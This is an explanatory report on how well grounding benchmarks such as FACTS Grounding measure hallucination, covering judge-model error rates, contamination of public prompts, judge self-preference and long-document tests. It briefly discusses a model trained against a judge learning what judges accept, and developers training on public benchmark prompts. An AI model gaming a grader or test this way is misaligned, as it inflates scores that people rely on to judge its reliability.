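The confidence intervals for Claude 4.5 Opus and o4-mini are about as wide as would be expected with half the prompts, so those two scores may come from only one split.

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o3 and o4-mini ranked at the bottom, as o1-mini and o1-preview did in version 1. Reasoning at length cannot fully explain their low scores, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also reason before they answer. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the gap, but o3 and o4-mini may add more details that are not in the source document, which lowers scores sharply under the all-or-nothing rule.

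Scores from versions 1 and 2 are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores from model developers, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. These appear to be version 1 scores. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, about 14 and 15 points lower on the same prompts. The preview may have differed a little from the final Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the drop probably comes from stricter grading. The fall in the top score from 83.6% in 2024 to 74.2% in 2025 therefore does not show that models became less reliable.

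Version 2 of FACTS Grounding is one of four benchmarks in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). The other three test parametric knowledge, web search and answering questions about images. The suite averages a model's scores on the four benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, but came fourth on grounding.

The leaderboard is on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. On 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from December, so the lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model.

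Developers' reports do not necessarily follow the version 2 method, even though Google DeepMind's *Evals* page describes it as a replacement for the original. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used three judges for FACTS Grounding when they tested models from the news and information company Thomson Reuters in August 2026. Their main results table combines factuality tests into one average, which readers cannot compare with a Kaggle leaderboard score.

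### Could models have seen the material before?

The documents come from the web, so models may have been trained on them. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this but give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* points out that the user requests and system instructions were new, even if the documents were not. People often ask new questions about well-known texts, so this is a realistic test. The argument was sound at launch but is now weaker for the public half of the benchmark, because anyone has been able to download those prompts and the judges' prompts since 17 December 2024. The files contain no reference answers to memorise, but a developer could use them to generate responses, keep the ones that pass and train a model on those. The public prompts can also influence a model less directly. *From Refuse to Richness* used 50 FACTS Grounding samples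 to check models during training, and choosing settings based on such checks favours models that do well on those prompts.

The private half of the prompts is better protected from being used in training, because Kaggle holds these prompts and runs the tests itself. But testing a commercial model means sending the prompts to the company that runs it, so the protection also depends on that company not training on them.

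A model that had learned the public prompts should score higher on them than on the private ones. Cheng and colleagues publish only the average of the two splits, so readers cannot check their results for such a gap. Even if they could, a gap of a few points in a later model would be weak evidence of contamination. In version 1, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 6.7 points higher on the public prompts before anyone outside the project could have trained on them. The split was random, so the cause was presumably chance or some difference in content between the halves.

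Jacovi and colleagues also argue that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, does not optimise it for grounding. Their task requires a model to set its own knowledge aside, even where the document contradicts that knowledge, but the scoring enforces this less strictly. FACTS Grounding does not alter its documents as Longpre and colleagues did, so a judge cannot determine whether the model took a supported claim from the document or remembered it.

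Chen and colleagues also describe a stage after pre-training in which a judge model compares each claim in a response with the supplied documents and labels it supported, contradicting or not found. The reward penalizes contradictions more than claims that are not found, and gives each additional supported claim a smaller bonus than the last. This reward is very close to what FACTS Grounding measures. Training a model this way is legitimate, and a higher score could reflect a real improvement. But the model may also learn what judge models tend to accept, which would raise its score without making it more reliable. There is no sign of inflated scores in this case, since the larger Thomson model averaged 73.7% on factuality, below the 76.2% average of the open model it was built from.

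The remaining argument is that no leading model has an unfair advantage on a leaderboard, because all of them have trained on large amounts of web data. But they may not have trained on the same pages, since developers filter their data differently and a later model's training data can include pages that did not exist earlier. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about their search benchmark, noting that training data and cutoff dates differ between models.

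Outsiders also cannot reliably check whether the models had equal exposure to the documents. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method of detecting contamination. Even if exposure were equal and changed every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would be right, but the scores could still be a poor guide to how the models handle a company's private files.

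## How far model-graded scores can be trusted

FACTS Grounding scores depend on judge models, which make many mistakes. For each version of the benchmark, Google compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on a small set of responses. Every judge it chose accepted between a third and just over half of the responses that people had found ungrounded. The judges can still rank models usefully, but the percentages are poor estimates of how often a model gives grounded responses.

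### Seven prompts for the version 1 judges

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of the three version 1 judges and kept the one with the highest macro-F1. With the simplest prompts, the judge gives one verdict on the whole response. With others, it labels each sentence or span, and one prompt adds a second query to check each sentence against the excerpt the judge quoted for it.

The paper puts the number of test responses at 402, but its error rates fit a total of 406, with 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded. The chosen prompts gave these results:

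| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed (false-positive rate) | Grounded responses rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 of 62 (56.5%) | 18 of 344 (5.2%) | 87.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 of 62 (45.2%) | 39 of 344 (11.3%) | 83.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 62 (32.3%) | 59 of 344 (17.2%) | 80.5% | 69.7% |

The three judges have nearly equal macro-F1 scores but make different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts almost every response, while GPT-4o catches more errors but also rejects more good responses.

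The prompt mattered more than the choice of judge. When asked for a single verdict, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 59 of the 62 ungrounded responses. With the second query, GPT-4o passed only 11 of those 62 but rejected 135 of the 344 grounded ones. That query includes only the quoted excerpt, so the judge may reject sentences whose support is partly elsewhere in the document.

The published figures are probably optimistic, because the best of seven prompts was chosen using the same responses that supply those figures. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers tuned a judge prompt on 540 labelled examples and then tested it on 108 new ones. One judge, Kimi, kept a kappa of 0.71, but DeepSeek, the model used for the tuning, fell from 0.56 to 0.35.

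### The version 2 judges on 320 responses

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested several models on 320 new responses, using the version 1 prompt and a slightly modified one. They give the ratio of grounded to ungrounded responses as 79:19, which does not add up to 100, but the true counts can be worked out from the other figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a recall of 83.33% and an accuracy of 75.94%. These match 210 of 252 grounded responses and 243 correct verdicts out of 320, which leaves 33 correct rejections among 68 ungrounded responses. The same totals fit the other judges:

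| Judge | Ungrounded caught (of 68) | Grounded rejected (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 | 75.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 | 67.8% | 53.2% |
| Pass every response | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1% |

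The version 2 judges often pass responses that people labelled ungrounded, with false-positive rates of 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.4% for GPT-5. Passing every response would be more accurate than using either judge, though its macro-F1 would be much lower. Most of the judges' rejections are also wrong according to the human labels, since people had found only 33 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 75 rejected responses ungrounded, and 46 of GPT-5's 115.

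The version 1 judges scored about 70% on the first set and between 53% and 60% on the new one. The new responses may be harder to judge, and the choice of prompts raised the first scores. Claude's drop may instead come from a change of prompt. If "version 1 prompt" here means the one that Gemini and GPT-4o used, Claude had already scored only 56.0% with it on the first set.

Small changes in prompt wording had large effects here too. With the version 1 prompt, GPT-5 caught 19 ungrounded responses and rejected 18 grounded ones. With the modified prompt, it caught 46 ungrounded responses and rejected 69 grounded ones, so the share of responses it passed fell from 88% to 64%.

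Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the human labels, as with RAGTruth. Neither FACTS paper reports how often the human raters agreed with one another on these responses. GPT-5 rejected 69 responses that the raters had labeled grounded. If half of those contained a hallucination that the raters missed, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 82% instead of 72%.

### The check on evasive answers

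Jacovi and colleagues used another 450 responses to test whether the judges could recognise answers that fail to address the request. The reported rates imply 150 positives and 300 negatives. They do not say which class counts as positive, but it is almost certainly the ineligible responses, since the judges rarely gave a positive verdict and the check disqualifies few responses on the leaderboard.

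| Judge | Ineligible caught (of 150) | Eligible wrongly flagged (of 300) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56 | 49 | 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 37 | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 16 | 55.2% |

Version 1 disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed, so together they could catch no more than the 29 ineligible responses that GPT-4o caught. At least 81% of the ineligible responses would have stayed in. The rule protects good answers, since it could wrongly disqualify at most 16 of the 300 eligible ones, but it makes the check a weak defence against a model that gives vague answers. Cheng and colleagues give no such figures for the version 2 judges.

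### From error rates to leaderboard scores

A judge's error rates determine how its scores relate to the truth. Let p be the share of a model's responses that are really grounded. The judge passes some of these correctly and some of the others by mistake:

observed score = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula to show that raw judge scores are biased. On the 320 responses, the two version 2 judges have an average recall of 78.0% and an average false-positive rate of 41.9%. If those rates held for every model, and leaving disqualification aside, the expected scores would be:

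| Responses really grounded | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 70.8% |
| 60% | 63.6% |
| 0% | 41.9% |

A model that always gave grounded responses would score 78%, and one that never did would score 42%. A true gap of 20 points between two models would therefore shrink to about seven. The judges would overrate models whose true share of grounded responses is below about 66% and underrate those above it.

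The formula also works in reverse:

p = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, it gives a true share of about 90%, but the uncertainty is large. The leaderboard's interval of ±2 points is about what the choice of prompts alone would produce. Lee and colleagues also count the uncertainty in the judge error rates, which here come from only 320 responses. By their method, the interval around 90% would be ±11 to ±14 points, depending on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

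### Why one set of error rates cannot fit every model

The same calculation fails at the bottom of the leaderboard. GPT-4.1's score of 45.6% would mean that only 10% of its responses were grounded, which is hard to believe. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the supposed minimum of 42%, so its true share of grounded responses would be minus 16%.

Disqualified answers may explain part of this, because they lower the score without affecting the grounding verdicts. But in version 1, disqualification lowered each model's average by at most 2.9 points, and adding that much back would still leave o3 below the 42% minimum. That minimum is uncertain by roughly ten points, because it was estimated from 68 ungrounded responses. Even a minimum of 32% would imply that more than 90% of o3's responses were ungrounded, so the judges' error rates are probably different for o3.

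Long, detailed responses would produce such a difference, because each added claim gives the judge another chance to fail the response, rightly or wrongly. If a judge detects each unsupported claim half the time, it will pass half of the responses that contain one such claim but only 6% of those that contain four. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of supported sentences, it will fail about 10% of fully grounded responses with ten sentences and 33% of those with forty.

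In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's reliability can vary with the model it grades. Fiedler had judges grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. Reliability was measured by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge no better than chance has a J of 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers and 0.09 when grading Gemma's.

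Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its raw judge score was 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using labelled answers from each model gave the right order but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points. These were not grounding tasks, but the FACTS judges have similarly modest J values, 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.40 for GPT-5. Correcting their scores with the rates from the 320 responses could also put two models in the wrong order.

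### Self-preference and averaging

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own responses higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. They do not explain how they calculated this, and a model whose responses really are better deserves a higher rating. Comparing the three judges' scores for one another helps to separate the two effects. These are averages over the public and private prompts before disqualification:

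| Model that wrote the responses | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

Among the three judge models, Gemini and Claude each give themselves the highest score, but GPT-4o scores Gemini slightly above itself, so self-preference is neither uniform nor large. The judges differ much more in strictness. Across all nine models in the first leaderboard, Gemini gave an average score of 84%, Claude 77% and GPT-4o 68%.

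Averaging over judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward its own company's models. If that bias added three points, averaging over three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would reduce it to one point, and all three companies would benefit equally. Version 2 has no judge from Anthropic or xAI, so the same bias could give Google's and OpenAI's models an advantage of about 1.5 points over Claude and Grok. That is too little to explain the seven-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could change the ranking of models with close scores.

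Averaging scores from several judges does not remove errors that the judges share. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then labelled a sample of the disagreements. Where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's labels, Llama's labels had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o's and −0.20 with the assessors'. The two models evidently had similar biases despite coming from different companies, so a second model may add less independent evidence than a second person would.

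A majority vote among several judges is not necessarily more accurate than the best single judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) combined judges' verdicts on FaithBench, a collection of disputed summaries. Four judges together reached a macro-F1 of 81.3%, while the best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 82.1% alone.

### What happens when the judges change

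People found 78.8% of the 320 responses grounded. The version 1 judges passed an average of 85.9% of the same responses, and the version 2 judges passed 70.3%. Replacing the judges and the prompt therefore lowered the score by almost 16 points.

The new judges are better at telling grounded responses from ungrounded ones, but on this set their average score is more than eight points below the human figure, while the old judges' average was seven points above it. Changing the judges therefore lowered the average by about 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about as much between the versions, going by the earlier figure on LLM Stats, so stricter grading could account for the whole drop.

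Scores on version 1 may also have been near their practical maximum. Given the judges' error rates on its own test set, a perfectly grounded model would have scored about 89%. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 87.8%, so a better model could hardly have scored higher.

Other benchmarks show the same shift in scores, usually with less effect on the ranking. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests AI agents, replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. One of Claude Opus 4.8's scores fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, but the order of the three models tested did not change on any of six measures. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which also tests agents, found that capable judges kept strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, while the middle of the ranking was less stable. It recommends against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

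*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is a counterexample. Its three judge models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI, disagreed about which responses were better as well as how high to score them. The choice of judge could therefore change which model ranked higher.

### The case for model grading

Human grading on this scale would be expensive. The 15 models in version 2 produced 25,785 responses, about 45% more than all of RAGTruth, and the documents are several times as long. Each new model adds another 1,719 responses. Even in the TREC comparison, trained assessors from the US standards institute NIST could check only the first passage cited for each sentence, and only for 36 topics.

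People also make mistakes when they grade. Thakur and colleagues had a second person reassess 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed. When the original assessor had not seen GPT-4o's label, the second person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some original assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as missing an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not show that GPT-4o was more accurate overall.

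The strongest argument for model grading is that system rankings tend to stay much the same even when some individual verdicts are wrong. GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same label (full, partial or no support) only 56% of the time. Yet their rankings of the 45 competing systems had a Kendall's τ correlation above 0.79, which means about nine in ten pairs of systems came out in the same order.

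In version 1 of FACTS Grounding, all three judges ranked the same two Gemini Flash models highest, the same three models next and OpenAI's two o1 models last, disagreeing only about the order within those groups. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, but both suggest that large differences on a leaderboard are real. A gap of less than about three points between two version 2 scores could plausibly be due to chance in the choice of prompts. With the error rates above, a measured gap of three points corresponds to a true gap of about eight.

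### Other studies of judges on grounding tasks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report higher agreement with people when a judge checks one claim or sentence at a time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges decided whether sources supported individual claims in AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator 90% of the time and with another 95%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the second annotator 94% of the time but with the first only 82%, because it flagged overstated claims that the first annotator accepted.

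*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with an annotator on 492 summary sentences. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%. At a 10% error rate, if errors were random, only 35% of ten-sentence responses would have every sentence labeled correctly. A benchmark that fails a response for one unsupported sentence therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a benchmark that reports the share of supported sentences.

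Errors in both directions can also cancel out in an average. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67, but the kappa between their scores for individual answers was only 0.40. GPT-5.4 estimated the chatbot's overall groundedness well but did not reliably identify which answers needed correcting.

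Tamber and colleagues tested the FACTS prompt outside Google on four sets of human-labelled summaries. With this prompt, GPT-4o averaged a macro-F1 of 71.9%, close to its result in Jacovi and colleagues' test. It scored between 76% and 79% on three of the sets and 56.2% on FaithBench.

FaithJudge got much better results on FaithBench by giving the judge other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people had marked in them. With nine such examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. FaithJudge's ranking of ten models reversed six of the 45 pairs in the human ranking, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing detector. To use this method for FACTS Grounding, Google would need people to label several responses to each of the 1,719 prompts.

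Another option, which needs fewer labels, is for people to label a sample of each model's responses. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are grounded and a researcher wants to estimate that share to within five percentage points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting GPT-5's verdicts would take about 1,900 labelled responses, because the judge's error rates have to be known precisely. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labelling about 140 of the model's own responses. The 1,900 labels would be worth the effort only if they could be reused for many models, which requires the judge to be equally reliable on all of them. Fiedler recommends combining human labels for some of each model's responses with the judge's verdicts on the rest.

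## What changes when the source text is long

Most of the results so far come from texts that a person could read in under ten minutes, but people also give models much longer documents. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, and notes that regulatory filings can exceed 100,000. A model that stays faithful to a short text may do much worse with documents of that length.

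### How long the texts are

| Dataset | Average text | Longest text | Longest text as a share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 381 words (about 510 tokens) | 1,749 words (about 2,300 tokens) | 0.2% |
| TRIVIA+ | 9,300 characters (about 2,300 tokens) | 94,000 characters (about 23,500 tokens) | 2.4% |
| FACTS Grounding | 2,500 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 3.2% |

The token figures in brackets are rough conversions. For RAGTruth's longest text, Liu, He and colleagues give an actual count of 2,632 tokens.

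"Long" means something different for each dataset. Niu and colleagues describe RAGTruth's prompts as longer than those in earlier hallucination datasets, but its question-answering texts average 243 words and never exceed 509. TRIVIA+ has some very long texts and many short ones. When *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares detectors by length, its "long" group starts at 5,000 characters, or about 1,250 tokens.

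FACTS Grounding has the highest maximum document length, but most of its documents are probably short. The five examples that Jacovi and colleagues print range from 900 to 2,100 tokens. The average across the dataset is 2,500 tokens, so at most 16% of the documents could have 16,000 or more. The leaderboard averages scores over all the documents, so a model could do badly on the longest ones and still score well.

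Current models accept far more text than the longest FACTS Grounding document. Gemini 4 Neon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI, enough for 28 documents of that length. But AI Toolbox lists only 32,000 tokens for Gemini app users without a paid plan, so a single document of that length would fill the window.

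### What a longer text adds

Suppose the kettle warranty is one of 60 in a manufacturer's 400-page handbook. The K2's terms are on page 212, and a model has to find them before it can answer questions about them.

The model may also have to combine passages that are far apart. If page 9 promises free postage to customers in Ireland, a customer there needs an answer based on both page 9 and page 212. A model that uses only page 212 will give a rule that is in the source text but doesn't apply to this customer.

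The handbook also contains many similar passages. Page 98 might describe a 12-month warranty for the K1 kettle in almost the same words. A model that confuses the two passages will give a wrong answer drawn from real text, which a reader may find harder to notice than an invented answer.

Finally, the model has to recognise when the answer is missing. This is easy with a four-sentence warranty that gives no repair time. With the handbook, the model has to check all 400 pages, some of which may give repair times for other appliances.

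### Why long texts are hard to label

A person reading 250 words a minute can finish an average RAGTruth text in a minute and a half, but would need more than an hour and a half for a text of 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words. At RAGTruth's pay of $25 an hour, having two people read one such text would cost $80. For 450 texts, the number in RAGTruth's test set, reading alone would cost $36,000.

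Annotators also make more mistakes on long texts. An annotator can confirm a grounded claim by finding one supporting passage, but has to check the whole text before labelling a claim as baseless. An annotator who searches for keywords instead may miss support that is worded differently and mark a grounded claim as a hallucination, or miss an exception and accept a claim that the text contradicts. The TRIVIA+ paper suggests that long texts may have made its annotators less accurate.

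Researchers have therefore designed tests that need less reading. Some researchers ask about details that experts can list in advance. Others plant facts in the text, generate whole documents from known facts, or require the model to cite the passages it used.

### Details in long regulations

The most realistic test uses documents that are naturally long. Roig (2026) notes in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* that LongBench v2 does this with human-annotated tasks on texts of 8,000 to two million words. DetailBench is closer to a grounding test because it measures whether a model reports the details of a document correctly. Liu, Chong and colleagues built it from 172 Chinese, American and European regulations and 150 synthetic ones for *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026). They had to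 reconstruct some of the Chinese standards from public descriptions of their clauses, so not all of the real regulations are original texts.

A model receives one to 15 documents and a question about whether a facility complies with them. It has to list the relevant requirements, and it can get five details of each one wrong. It might change a pressure limit of 70 MPa to 75 MPa, replace MPa with bar, extend a rule for stationary storage to all storage, weaken "shall" to "should", or omit the condition that a rule applies only above 50 MPa.

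In one item of about 25,000 tokens, the question is about a hydrogen store operating at 75 MPa. The standard sets a maximum of 70 MPa, but the model gave the maximum as 75, apparently copying the number from the question. A facility that breaks the rule would then seem to comply.

Three experts annotated each item and agreed on the details with a kappa of 0.76. The detail error rate is the share of these details a model gets wrong. A program requires an exact match for limits and units. For other details, it accepts an answer whose word-overlap F1 with the experts' wording is at least 80%, and people review borderline cases. This rule could miss some serious errors, since a model that dropped "not" from a 12-word condition would still have an F1 of 96%.

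Liu, Chong and colleagues report results at three lengths for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They also trained a version of it on pairs of answers that differed in a single detail, so that it learned to prefer the correct one:

| Input length | Documents | Test items | Details wrong | Details wrong after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000–16,000 tokens | 1–3 | 1,215 | 22% | 8% |
| 16,000–32,000 tokens | 3–8 | 519 | 29% | 11% |
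| 32,000–64,000 tokens | 8–15 | 266 | 36% | 15% |

The error rate rises with length both before and after training, but the last row is hard to interpret because its inputs exceed the 32,000-token window that Liu, Chong and colleagues list for the model. The rise from 22% to 29% is better evidence, although the longer inputs also contain more documents and therefore more rules to confuse. Over all lengths, a larger 72-billion-parameter version got 14% of details wrong, compared with 28% for the small one. That difference is as large as the one between the shortest and longest inputs.

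### Facts planted in a novel

Planting a fact lets researchers control where the evidence is. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories with about two million tokens. Models may know Balzac from training, but they cannot have learned the invented facts. The researchers made shorter versions of the text by summarising it piece by piece.

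Each quiz has 30 questions that test whether a model can repeat a fact stated in the text, draw an inference from planted facts, and recognise when the text contains no answer. In the main experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put the planted facts in one paragraph. They placed it at ten positions, from a tenth of the way through the text to the end, and used ten text lengths up to each model's maximum.

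They also compared two prompts. The standard prompt tells the model to give the most logical answer that it can clearly infer from the text. The strict prompt adds that if the text neither states nor implies an answer, the model must reply that it is not mentioned, and it ends with "Don't make it up." At each model's maximum length, the results for the standard and strict prompts were:

| Model | Text length | Stated facts correct | Inferences correct | No invented answer |
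|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 tokens | 99% / 97% | 98% / 99% | 86% / 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 tokens | 89% / 72% | 88% / 68% | 73% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 tokens | 68% / 67% | 48% / 48% | 78% / 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 tokens | 99% / 97% | 92% / 94% | 84% / 87% |

The strict prompt made GPT-5 mini more cautious in general. It invented answers to 10% of the unanswerable questions instead of 27%, but its accuracy on stated facts also fell by 17 points. Assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the strict prompt would be worth using only if at least half of the questions had no answer. Accuracy on stated facts fell less on shorter texts. Averaged over all lengths, it fell from 96.4% to 90.3%.

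The prompt's wording may be part of the cause. It allows clear inferences but also prohibits any "inference beyond the text", so a cautious model might decline questions it could answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also warn that a model could get a perfect score for not inventing answers by refusing every question. FACTS Grounding checks for evasive answers because of the same weakness.

Finding facts and staying grounded need separate scores, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window. At that length, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the stated facts but also invented answers to 14% of the questions the text didn't answer.

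The paragraph's position affected the accuracy of two models. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stated facts dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 made correct inferences only about half the time when the facts were near the middle, and did better when they were near the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found almost all stated facts at every position.

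In another experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili placed ten facts in texts of the maximum length, using nine patterns. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini correctly answered all ten questions about stated facts when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, but none when the facts were packed around the middle. They calculate that chance would produce such a difference about once in 100,000 times.

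That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model gave them all in one response. A single bad response, such as a blanket refusal, could produce ten failures at once, so repeating each quiz several times would give stronger evidence. The result also doesn't support the claim that spreading facts out causes the failure, because the facts were more concentrated in the pattern that failed. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are better evidence for that claim, because the model drew at most 20% of the inferences correctly when the facts were near both ends, even though none were in the middle.

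A judge model graded the answers against a stored key, and a person agreed with its grades on 59 of the 60. Comparing a short answer with a key is easier than checking a long response against a document, so this agreement is weak evidence of how accurate the FACTS Grounding judges are.

### Generated documents with known answers

A novel contains little that resembles the planted facts, while a company's files may contain hundreds of similar contracts. Roig imitates such files by generating whole collections of documents. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses fixed templates to turn the entries into documents. It can therefore work out the answer to every question from the database, without annotators or judge models. It can also generate a new collection at any time, so models cannot have learned the answers in training.

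Some questions need one document, and others require counting, adding or comparing across several. The rest have no answer, because they ask about something that appears nowhere in the collection or about a detail that a particular document omits. Roig defines a model's fabrication rate as the share of these unanswerable questions that it answers wrongly.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and processed 172 billion tokens. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, and the last row averages the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths:

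| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Average of the same 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

Roig emphasises that fabrication rises steeply with length and that no model kept its rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens. But only 11 models were tested at that length, and they did not include GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for the other seven. Most of the increase in the average came after 128,000 tokens, much of it from GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7. Without those two, the average is 26.3% at 32,000 tokens, 29.8% at 128,000 and 34.8%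 at 200,000. A moderate rise is typical, but some models suddenly become unreliable at a length they officially support.

These rates apply only to questions without an answer. If 5% of users' questions had no answer and a model invented one for a quarter of them, about 1% of all its responses would contain an invented answer.

Accuracy fell more on questions that required combining documents than on those that required finding a fact in one. As the source text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 82% on questions about single documents, and from 93% to 61% on questions that required several.

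A model can also be good at finding facts but still invent answers when the text doesn't contain them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, so they would score about equally on a test with only answerable questions. But Llama invented answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions, and GLM to 3.4%.

Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves without stopping. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one. In slightly more than half of Roig's comparisons, a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate, although people often choose temperature zero because they expect more factual answers.

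The software that runs a model can also affect how often it fabricates. At 32,000 tokens and temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 6.4% on one type of server and 14.4% on another. Roig suspects the servers had different versions of the same program. Other models varied much less between servers.

### Answers that cite passages

A citation spares the reader from searching the whole document. In DetailBench, the model must support each requirement by naming a document and a segment of it and giving a quotation. A program then compares the cited segments with those the experts chose. Precision is the share of the model's citations that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' segments that the model cites.

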